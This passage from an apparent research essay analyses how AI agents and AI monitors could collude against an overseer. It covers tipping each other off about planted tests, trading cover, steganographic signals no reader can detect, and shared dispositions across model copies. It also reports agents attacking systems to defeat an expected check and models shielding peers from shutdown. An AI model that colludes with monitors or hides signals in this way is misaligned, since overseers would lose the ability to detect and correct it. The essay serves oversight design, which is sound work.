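The other condition is that the agent does not tell the monitor which cases are tests. In Rahman's scheme the agent always knows which they are, because the overseer has asked it to commit the violation. If it tells the monitor, the monitor can collect every payment without checking anything. Rahman calls this "overt failure to be collusion-proof" a notable weakness of the contract.

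The overseer can make the agent's free advice to the monitor useless by changing how it pays the agent. Suppose the overseer pays the agent 1 whenever the monitor reports "clean", even when it has asked the agent to commit a violation. The agent then always gains from a clean report and would claim to have done good work whether or not it had, so the monitor has no reason to believe it.

The monitor can still pay the agent to reveal a test. In the example, the monitor earns 10 for identifying a test, while the agent gives up at most 1 by revealing it, so both gain if the monitor shares its reward. Rahman finds that no payment scheme can prevent this collusion with one agent and one monitor, but that adding a second agent makes a collusion-proof scheme possible.

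Advance warning of tests would help two models that trade favours even more. They could cover for every real violation and still show the overseer a perfect test record by reporting every planted one. In the mutual review game, the penalty for failing a test would no longer matter, so c would fall back to 4, the level set by the forgone reward and ordinary audits.

Unlike Ann, an overseer of AI models can insert the violation into a copy of the agent's finished transcript, so the agent never learns of the test and can't tell the monitor about it. Such tests are harder to make realistic, because the inserted violation has to fit the rest of the transcript. The overseer also has to keep the test schedule from any model that might share it. Audits of real work are still useful, because their results don't depend on whether the monitor recognises tests.

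### Monitors who watch monitors

The overseer could also have a second model check the monitor's verdicts, and a third model check the second's. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies such chains when each monitor can make a deal with the next.

In the model, the first monitor can investigate the agent at a cost and then accuse it or close the case. If it accuses the agent, a second monitor decides whether to investigate the first for accusing without proof, and so on up the chain. Investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. Any monitor that finds proof can sell its silence to the one it investigated.

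Preventing both collusion and false accusations requires a larger reward for each successive monitor. The reward for a true accusation must be at least as large as the penalty on the accused, who would otherwise bribe the monitor to stay silent. But a large reward also makes false accusations attractive, so the penalty for a false accusation must be larger still. The next monitor could take a bribe to ignore the false accusation, so its reward must match this larger penalty.

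Suppose each monitor investigates half the time, closes the case otherwise, and detects 80 per cent of the false accusations it investigates. A false accusation then has a 40 per cent chance of exposure, so the penalty must be at least 2.5 times the reward. If the first monitor's reward is 10, the second monitor needs a reward of 25, the third 62.5 and the sixth almost 1,000.

No organisation can keep raising rewards forever. At some level the monitors stop investigating honestly, the monitors below them realise this and stop too, and so on down the chain. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit, nobody in the chain investigates truthfully in an equilibrium without collusion. The proof assumes that every monitor cares only about its own payoff and that every neighbouring pair can make a deal.

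Arranging the monitors in a circle doesn't obviously help. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed having B watch A, C watch B and A watch C. The mutual review game is the smallest possible version of this arrangement. Strulovici considers Hurwicz's circle vulnerable to collusion because each monitor indirectly controls the one watching it.

Second monitors may still be useful despite these results. Tests and audits by an overseer who won't take bribes put someone honest at the end of the chain, a case the theorem excludes. Two AI monitors may also have no means of paying each other. But more monitors of the same kind can't replace the honest overseer. People at Anthropic read very few transcripts, and how much their reading deters collusion depends on whether it includes a random sample of everything the monitors passed or rejected.

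### Changing partners

Random pairing weakens collusion by delaying the punishment for breaking a deal, rather than by making the deal less rewarding in each round. Suppose each model has N possible partners, the overseer draws one of them at random each round, and each model remembers only its own history with that partner. A model that breaks the deal isn't punished until it meets the same partner again.

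The two meet in the next round with probability 1/N. The chance that they first meet again in the round after is (1 − 1/N)/N, and so on. Weighting each possibility by how far away it is gives the effective discount factor between meetings:

δ/N + δ²(1 − 1/N)/N + δ³(1 − 1/N)²/N + … = (δ/N)/(1 − δ + δ/N).

With δ = 0.95 and ten partners, this is about 0.66. With 28 partners it is 0.404, which is above the threshold of 0.4. With 29 it is 0.396, so the deal fails when N is 29 or more.

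The deal fails with fewer partners if the models observe each other poorly or the overseer audits more often. The table gives the smallest number of partners at which it fails. The "sharp log" is the clearer of the two shared records of reopened cases.

| What the pair faces | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect observation, audits of 1 case in 10 | 14 | 29 | 149 |
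| Sharp log, audits of 1 case in 10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Perfect observation, audits of 3 cases in 10 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

Combining measures can therefore require far fewer resources than relying on one. At δ = 0.95, an overseer needs a pool of 29 partners if it audits one case in ten, but only five if it audits three in ten.

Pools at large AI companies may already be far bigger than this. With 30,000 separate partners, about the number of agents Anthropic runs at once, a pair would need a δ of about 0.99995. If memory stayed within pairs, more rotation would add almost nothing, so the important question is whether it does.

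### Strangers who enforce a norm

Members of a group can keep cooperating even if they never recognise one another. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) analyse populations in which players meet at random and see only what their current partner does.

In the simplest strategy, each model covers for its partners until one of them reports it, and after that it reports every partner it meets. Those partners do the same, so a single report eventually leads the whole population to stop covering. Nobody has to know who reported first, because the spread of reporting harms every model.

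Suppose 30 models play the mutual review game this way at δ = 0.95, so that each has 29 possible partners. If one model starts reporting, two models report in the next round, about four in the round after, then seven, 13 and 21. After seven rounds, almost all 30 are reporting. The first model to report earns a little over 40 in total, compared with 120 from covering. A pool of 30 is just large enough to break a deal based on memory within pairs, but this deal holds easily because it needs a δ of only about 0.8.

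Enlarging the pool does little to help the overseer, because the infection roughly doubles each round at first. It would still reach nearly all of a pool of 30,000 in about 20 rounds.

In the lecture on repeated games, Wolitzky explains a weakness in Kandori's strategy. A patient model that encounters a report early on may prefer to keep covering for a while to slow the spread of reporting. If so, the threat of punishment isn't credible. Ellison solved this by making the punishment milder. For example, the players might all return to cooperation when they see a random public event that happens occasionally.

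According to Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023), the punishment must be severe enough that a model covers while everyone else seems to be covering, but mild enough that it is willing to report once reporting has started to spread. Both conditions can hold if the models are patient, because the benefit of covering comes from keeping others from switching to reporting, and that benefit is smaller once some have already switched.

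Milder punishment also makes the norm more robust to mistakes. Under the original strategy, one mistaken report would eventually end all covering. Ellison showed that under milder punishment, patient players can stay close to full cooperation if mistakes are rare enough.

This robustness has limits that an overseer can use. Wolitzky notes that the result holds for a fixed population as mistakes become very rare. It doesn't apply when a growing population makes a steady number of mistakes in total. Players who always defect are a more serious problem for collusion, and not only under infection strategies. In the example, one monitor that always reported would set off a collapse from the first round and another after every return to covering. A few honest monitors can make a pair's threats more credible when signals are private, but in a large anonymous pool they are more likely to end the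 collusion.

An overseer that rotates partners should also hide each model's name and history from the other models. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or licence, that changes with its behaviour. Shared notes about which models report their partners would be labels of this kind, as would a visible record of past verdicts. Either would return the effective discount factor to δ.

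### Rotating copies of one model

Rotation may have no effect if the partners are copies of one model. A monitor that covers for an agent because it shares the agent's goal, or because it dislikes reporting anyone, will do the same for the next copy. Rotation doesn't prevent copy reasoning either, since that reasoning applies equally to every copy in the pool.

The 30,000 partners may also have only a few distinct dispositions among them, despite having separate memories, if they run on a few sets of weights. Reassignment helps against collusion that relies on memory. Whether adding different models would help against collusion that comes from shared dispositions is a separate question.

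Rotating genuinely different monitors also has a drawback, because a newcomer doesn't know the agent's earlier work. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books and might do better with assignments of several years. An overseer could keep the same monitor with an agent for a whole project and then reassign the monitor. But a shorter assignment gives the monitor and agent less reason to collude, because they have less to gain from cooperating later.

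### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on these measures comes from human auditors. In 1996, Gujarat's High Court began requiring the most polluting factories to submit annual environmental audits to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

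Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a package with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the factory had no control over the payment.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
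- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The old system produced many false reports. Auditors of the comparison factories reported that only 7 per cent of readings for particulates in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, while back-checks found that 59 per cent were. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

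The package made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the package had merely attracted better auditors.

The factories' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so factories slightly above the limit had less reason to act.

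Nobody knows exactly how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing the parts separately would have required a larger sample, and might still not have answered the question, since the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors might just keep the higher pay or return it to the factory as a kickback. Back-checks without random assignment would still give auditors a reason to be lenient, since lenient auditors get rehired. And randomly assigned auditors who earned less than an audit cost would still have to skip measurements.

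There is some indirect evidence on two parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under that system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend and the comparison group. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so this estimate depends on their assumptions about the trend. Auditors also reported more accurately at comparison factories if inspectors had recently back-checked one of their other clients, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

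The results of the Gujarat experiment are encouraging for random checks combined with pay for accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of breaking up a repeated bargain. Random assignment also stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors, whereas AI agents don't usually choose or pay their monitors. In addition, not every false report involved an auditor who knowingly covered for a violation. An auditor who never took a reading may not have known whether the factory was over the limit, which makes that auditor more like an idle monitor than a colluding one.

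The back-checks served much the same purpose as Rahman's tests, without staged violations. Pollution varies on its own, so an auditor who didn't measure it couldn't reliably guess what the inspectors would find. However, the researchers warn that inspectors might start colluding with auditors over a longer period, and two years was too short to rule this out.

Gujarat adopted part of the package statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulators can choose who audits a particular factory. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the state also introduced fixed fees but had not yet started on-site rechecks. Officials still reviewed the audit reports, but a desk review can't show whether an auditor took the readings. By the researchers'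 reasoning, auditors who expect no rechecks can keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

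## Do several different monitors make collusion harder?

An overseer can have several monitors review the same work instead of moving one monitor from agent to agent. The agent then has more monitors to win over, and monitors that differ from each other are less likely to cover for the same violation. But the number of monitors matters only if the agent has to bargain with them. If they cover for it because of something they have in common, adding more of the same kind does almost nothing to prevent collusion.

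### More monitors to win over

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation if it isn't exposed, and each monitor loses 4 by covering for it. If one report is enough to expose the violation, the agent has to bribe every monitor. Bribing two monitors takes at least 8, which can still leave the agent a gain, but bribing three takes at least 12, more than the violation is worth. If exposure requires reports from two of the three monitors, the agent needs to bribe only two, so it can gain from the violation again.

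Extra reviewers also weaken a trade of favours. Suppose every model in a group reviews all the others, and one report is enough to expose a violation. In a group of three, a model that covers for both of the others gains 10 and loses 8, so it keeps 2 per round instead of 6, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.4 to 0.8. In a group of four, it would lose 12, more than it gains, so no deal is possible. But if exposure takes two reports, each model in the group of four needs only two of its three reviewers to cover for it. The models can split the covering evenly, so that each covers twice per round, and the deal holds again when δ ≥ 0.8.

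Economists have made a similar case for dividing supervision. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting tasks and information among several corruptible regulators can protect against capture, because each has less discretion to abuse. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of the earlier technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes much further. It argues from elementary game theory that collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems "can readily be avoided".

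The argument that using several monitors makes collusion harder is strongest when each system could gain by defecting. An agent doesn't have to persuade monitors that already share its goal, and each additional one would be as willing to cover for it as the first.

### Three monitors with a common cause

Suppose each of three monitors covers for 30 per cent of violations. If they do so independently, all three cover for 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of violations. Ten independent monitors with the same rate would all cover for about six violations in a million.

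Now suppose that 20 per cent of violations are of a kind that all three monitors have learned to cover for, and that each covers for the rest independently with probability 0.125. Each monitor still covers for 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30 per cent overall, so testing them one at a time reveals no difference. But all three now cover in

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2 per cent of cases.

More monitors of this kind could never bring the figure below 20 per cent.

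An overseer might look for a common cause by measuring the correlation between pairs of monitors, which is about 0.58 here. But pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the monitors fail together. Three monitors with the same individual rates and pairwise correlations could all cover for the model in anywhere from 12.5 to 21.3 per cent of cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured the gap on a test of 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models, from 21 developers, failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and faulty reference answers could account for some of the failures. Still, an overseer would do better to send the same planted tests to every monitor and count how often they all fail than to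 rely on pairwise correlations. With 30 shared tests, it should expect about six joint failures from the monitors whose failures share a cause and about one from the independent monitors.

### Sellers that differ from each other

Nobody seems to have tested whether a mixed panel of monitors colludes less than a uniform one, so the nearest evidence again comes from pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models set prices in the same kind of simulated market as the Q-learning experiments. Most sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each seller normally saw its own sales and profits, and everyone's prices, for up to 100 previous rounds. Each condition had ten runs, and a run ended once prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price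 was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One with less data | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One Q-learning program, no longer learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| One Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
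| One large model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |

Each seller's prompt set its patience, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones. The seller with less data couldn't see its rival's past prices.

Repeated-game theory predicts that both of these differences should weaken a deal. Each party has to meet the threshold for δ, so the deal depends on the less patient one. When one party observes poorly, the other party's threshold rises. In the mutual review game, if model A notices only half of B's reports and never has a false alarm, B needs δ ≥ 4/(4 + 6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57 to keep the deal, instead of 0.4.

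But the theory doesn't explain everything the sellers did. In one typical run with mixed patience, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. If the impatient seller had cared only about immediate profit, it would have charged about $1.55 in that round, according to the study's demand formula. Its higher price may be why prices stayed 10 per cent above the competitive level.

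The Q-learning result is harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues think the two algorithms couldn't interpret each other's signals, since the language model kept trying to stabilise prices and the Q-learning program didn't respond. But that program had trained with another Q-learning program, so the unfamiliar partner may matter as much as the different algorithm, as in the rematching experiments.

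The figures for larger groups understate collusion because they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers lowers that price, to about $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five by the same demand formula. Prices were 46 per cent above these levels with three sellers, 23 per cent with four and 15 per cent with five. The three sellers charged $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, although it is also a round number that is easy to agree on. Adding a third seller therefore didn't weaken collusion, and even five sellers charged well above the competitive price.

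When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, differences between the sellers had less effect. Two patient sellers priced 57 per cent above the competitive level. This fell to 36 per cent when the sellers differed in patience and to 42 per cent when they had unequal data. A plain instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices far more, taking the patient pair's average from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above the cost of $1. Each of these conditions had only five runs.

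### A strong agent and a weaker monitor

Collusion remained almost intact when the two sellers were models of different sizes. The smaller seller was a 14-billion-parameter version of the same DeepSeek model, and the two became leader and follower. In a typical run, the larger model held its price fairly steady, at an average of $1.82 over the first 344 rounds, and mentioned avoiding a price war 97 times. The smaller model experimented more, changing its price 83 times compared with the larger model's 48, before it learned to stay near its rival's price. Once the smaller model had settled between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one moved to $1.75 and gained a somewhat larger market share without provoking a response.

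The pricing result suggests that overseers shouldn't rely on a cheap monitor being too simple to collude with a frontier agent. The follower only had to recognise a stable pattern and fit in with it, without devising the arrangement or fully understanding it. The leader also gained more from the arrangement, so a stronger agent might get a monitor to cover for it on terms that favour the agent.

The analogy is loose, though. Unlike most monitors, the smaller seller saw its profit after every round. The two sellers also shared a developer and a training method, and the capability gap between a frontier agent and its monitor may be much larger than the gap between these two models. The unequal pair also took more than twice as long to settle as the equal pair, which would give rotation more time to break up the relationship.

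### Do different developers' models fail together?

Choosing monitors from different developers is the obvious way to make a panel more varied. Researchers have mostly tested whether this works by comparing models' errors. Shared errors show how much models from different companies have in common, though making an error isn't the same as covering for the monitored model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard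 and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes have become more alike as their capabilities have grown, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance. The measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible, so agreement of 91 per cent would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

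More recent tests of AI judges suggest that the problem is now severe. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. The judges were right about 92 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

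effective judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

A panel of three frontier models from three companies was equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent judges. Across six frontier judges, the errors of models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas about 0.02 per cent would be expected from independent judges. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges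 to 1.9.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of these correlations, although hard questions alone could produce them. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how weaker models did, the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed. In Kohli's main test, shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

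Models also make correlated errors outside grading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging 30 estimates from the same model typically gave only about 2 per cent of the error reduction expected from independent, unbiased estimates.

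### Which differences count?

Coming from different developers is weak evidence that monitors are independent. Using a monitor from another developer may reduce the leniency that some models show towards their own family, but Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. The models that protected their peers from shutdown came from six developers, so a panel drawn from all six could also share a reluctance to report, even if its members never made the same factual error.

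Rewording the instructions doesn't seem to help much. On the main test in Hossain and colleagues' study, judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same style. Changing what the instructions ask for may matter more, since the sellers' time horizon affected their prices. But a monitor's instructions already forbid covering for the model it monitors, so the overseer has less left to change.

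Giving monitors different information has the clearest effect. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested monitors that decide whether a company's AI agent may make a payment. Twelve monitors were built by pairing each of four small models with each of three records to check payments against: the invoice, the company's own vendor file and the vendor's website. When one record was false, the fraud fooled monitors that relied on it, whichever model they ran on, and almost never fooled the others. In a later test of frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right and wrong on exactly the same 1,020 verdicts, and each failed only when the record it was reading was false.

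These monitors were deceived, so the result would not apply to a monitor that colludes. A monitor that shares the agent's goal can read a true record, recognise the fraud and approve it anyway. Giving each of three copies of that monitor a separate record would protect against a false record but not against the copies' shared willingness to approve fraud.

A monitor that isn't a language model differs in a more useful way. Zanolini also tested a simple program that compares a payment's details with the vendor file. Such a program can't be persuaded by misleading text and has no goal to share with the agent. But it can check only what someone has turned into a rule, so it could confirm an account number or detect a deleted test but couldn't determine whether research had been subtly sabotaged.

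### One report or a majority?

An overseer with several monitors also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases contain a violation, each monitor covers for 30 per cent of violations, and each independently flags 1 per cent of innocent cases. The table compares independent covering with the earlier example of a common cause.

| Rule for flagging a case | Violations passed, independent monitors | Violations passed, common cause | Innocent cases flagged |
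| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor working alone | 30 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Any one of three reports | 3 | 20 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three report | 22 | 23 | 30 |
| All three report | 66 | 46 | fewer than 1 |

If the monitors are independent, acting on any single report is the best way to catch violations, but it triples the false alarms. People at Anthropic read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, so 3,000 would overwhelm them. If the monitors tend to miss the same violations for a common reason, no voting rule can catch the ones that every monitor has passed. In that case, moving to a majority rule lets through only three more violations and removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, but it looks attractive mostly because the panel was adding so little.

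False alarms can have a common cause too. If all three monitors flagged the same innocent cases, every rule would flag about 1,000 of them, and requiring a majority would no longer filter any out.

In Zanolini's experiments, some simple approval rules blocked most of the correct payments. Many of these payments came with misleading text meant to make monitors reject them. In a pilot, a rule that required all twelve monitors to approve a payment blocked 98.5 per cent of correct payments. In the main test, a majority rule blocked 57 per cent, and the best rule based on counting or weighting votes blocked 7.4 per cent. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different records blocked 0.9 per cent and let through as few frauds as the best voting rule.

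This last rule fails if the only monitors still approving correct payments all read the same record, because falsifying that record could make them all approve a fraud. One misleading text produced this situation. Adding the simple program as a thirteenth monitor fixed this for every attack in the study.

The rule an overseer uses to combine monitors' reports determines how many monitors must collude to hide a violation. If the overseer acts on any single report, one honest monitor is enough to expose the violation. But one careless or malicious monitor can also hold up innocent work, so the overseer has to check reports before penalising an agent. A majority rule protects innocent agents better, but two colluding monitors can outvote an honest one. An overseer could avoid part of this trade-off by using the majority rule for routine cases and having people review a random sample of reports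 made by only one monitor.

### When the different monitor is a weaker one

Weaker models make different mistakes from frontier models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier judges. Adding the five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were right only 66 per cent of the time, and the mixed panel's majority verdict was correct on 91.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the frontier judges were less accurate and the mixed panel did better, with 71 per cent against 68.

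Disagreement with a weak monitor may therefore be mostly noise. Jha (2026) similarly found in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that an extra monitor's value depended much more on its skill than on its pretrained family.

Adding a second monitor can produce many false alarms for each extra violation it catches. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cases are violations, and a strong monitor passes 10 of them and flags 1 per cent of innocent cases. A weaker monitor from another developer catches half of the violations the strong one passes, but flags 5 per cent of innocent cases. If the overseer acts whenever either monitor flags a case, adding the weaker monitor catches five more violations and produces nearly 5,000 more false alarms, or about 1,000 for each additional catch.

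The extra catches could still be worthwhile if they are violations that the strong monitor recognised but concealed, since improving that monitor's ability to detect violations would never reveal them. To reduce the number of flags it has to review, the overseer might ask the strong monitor to recheck everything the weak one flags. A colluding monitor could then dismiss the reports that might expose it. The overseer would need to use a different model for the recheck or read a random sample of the dismissed reports itself.

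## Can collusion be detected from the records it leaves?

An overseer that can't prevent every deal can still look for signs of one. A monitor's verdicts, the transcripts it judged and the results of later audits accumulate whether or not anyone suspects collusion. Competition authorities have similar records of prices and bids, and economists have devised statistical tests, called screens, to search them for traces of a cartel. A screen checks the records for something that honest behaviour would rule out.

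### What honest behaviour rules out

In 1993, Porter and Zona studied bids for highway paving contracts on Long Island, where some firms belonged to a bid-rigging ring. A competing firm's bid depends on its costs. Among firms outside the ring, the same cost measures explained both who bid lowest and how the other bids ranked. Within the ring, costs helped explain the lowest bid but not the order of the rest, because the ring never meant those bids to win.

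An honest monitor's misses should depend on how hard the violations are to spot, not on which model committed them. Suppose an honest monitor misses 5 per cent of easy violations and 40 per cent of hard ones. A colluding monitor that is equally good at spotting violations, but deliberately passes a fifth of those it recognises in one model's work, will pass 24 per cent of that model's easy violations and 52 per cent of its hard ones. Collusion is easiest to detect among the easy violations, because an honest monitor rarely misses them. Out of 30, an honest monitor would pass one or two, and the colluding monitor would pass about seven.

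Porter and Zona could compare the ring with firms outside it. Similarly, an overseer could compare how a monitor treats its partner with how it treats other agents, as long as the violations are equally difficult to detect. This comparison can reveal favours to one partner, but not a monitor that covers for every agent. To detect such a monitor, the overseer needs audits that contradict its verdicts on all agents, preferably on violations that its written reasoning shows it recognised.

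Prices that barely move are another warning sign. Competitive prices move with costs, but a cartel may hold its price steady to avoid misunderstandings among its members. In 2006, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues examined a cartel that had rigged bids to supply frozen perch to the US military. When the cartel collapsed, the average price fell by 16 per cent and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

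The number of violations a monitor reports should also vary. If it reports about 100 a week and the cases are unrelated, chance alone should typically move the total up or down by about 10. A year of weekly totals between 98 and 102 would need an explanation, though the cause could be innocent, such as an instruction to flag the most suspicious 0.1 per cent of transcripts. It would be more worrying if reports stayed flat while audits found more and more violations. It would also be more worrying if the monitor's risk scores bunched just below the level that triggers a review, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did just below the legal limit.

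In a 1983 study, Porter looked for sudden changes in the pricing of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when such cartels were legal. He assumed that each week belonged to either a cooperative period or a price war, and used freight rates and shipments to estimate which. In some periods, rates were substantially lower than demand and costs could explain, and those periods roughly matched the price wars reported in the trade press.

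Two models that punish each other after a bad signal would leave a similar trace. Their reports of each other's violations would rise together and then fall together, even though their work had not changed. An update to the models or their instructions could cause the same pattern, but the overseer knows when it made such updates. Looking for this pattern detects only deals that sometimes break down. A monitor that covers for an agent because it shares the agent's goal has no reason to punish it, so the monitor's verdicts would not show these jumps.

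These screens all depend on assumptions about costs, demand or difficulty, and a suspect can always claim that its circumstances were unusual. In 2022, Chassang, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner published tests that hold under many different models of competition. They noticed that in Japanese public works auctions, where the lowest bid wins, very few losing bids were close to the winning one. Suppose a firm wins 100 contracts with bids of 100 each, and would have lost only two of them if it had bid 101. If each contract costs the firm 90, the higher bid would have raised its total profit from 1,000 to 98 × 11 = 1,078. The higher bid would have been more profitable at any cost above 51, so an investigator can conclude that the firm probably wasn't competing for profit without knowing its costs.

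A similar test for monitors would check whether a monitor had missed rewards that it could easily have earned. Suppose it gains 8 for a correct report and loses 2 for a false one, so reporting increases its expected reward whenever a violation is more than 20 per cent likely. Audits then show that, among the cases it did not report where an agent had deleted a failing test, 30 per cent were violations. Reporting all of these cases would have earned it an average of 8 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = 1 more per case, even if it could not tell which ones were violations.

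This test would flag few honest monitors, but it would miss many colluding ones. If only one case in 1,000 is a violation and no visible feature identifies a riskier group, a monitor could cover for every violation without crossing the 20 per cent threshold. Failing the test also doesn't prove collusion, because a monitor that is lenient or has stopped checking forgoes the same rewards.

### Screens that the colluders know about

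A cartel that knows steady prices attract attention can vary them. The screen then no longer detects the cartel, but varying prices may be expensive. Suppose a monitor reviews ten agents that break the rules equally often, and it covers for only one, its partner. To hide this from an overseer known to compare its misses across agents, the monitor would have to pass a violation by each of the other nine for every one it passes for its partner. In the mutual review game, each cover lowers the monitor's payoff by 4, so a favour that raises the partner's payoff by 10 would lower the monitor's by 40. The pair would do better to drop the deal, or to cover so rarely that the difference could be chance. A known screen can therefore limit how much two models cover for each other even if it never catches them.

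Screens can also backfire by giving cartels a new punishment. If honest firms sometimes fail a screen, a cartel can threaten to steer a disloyal member into an investigation. In separate work on cartels that adapt, Ortner, Chassang and their colleagues recommend tests that competitive firms pass almost every time, whatever their circumstances, and prove that such tests create no new collusive equilibria.

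AI models may respond to a check by damaging the evidence. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) finds that when auditing is stronger, the violations it fails to deter are better hidden. The paper applies its theory to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents were supposed to solve security puzzles by particular means. Many already had the answers from unauthorised sources but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check they expected on their methods, although OpenAI's grader made no such check.

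According to Gans and Holden, rare, unpredictable audits with heavy penalties can still deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it. If agents can erase the evidence, the overseer has to make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. An overseer that relies on screens should therefore keep verdicts and audit results where neither model can alter them.

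### Why reading the messages is not enough

Screens can reveal collusion only after many verdicts. No reader can detect a perfectly hidden code, so reading what two models write to each other won't necessarily reveal collusion sooner.

Suppose two sellers agree to use an arbitrary feature of a message's wording to signal "hold your price" or "lower it". If the feature would appear just as often in innocent messages, everyone else sees the same messages at the same frequencies with or without the code, so even a more capable reader can't detect it from the messages alone.

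This limit has a mathematical form. Researchers often rate a detector by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For any monitor that reads only messages,

AUROC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2),

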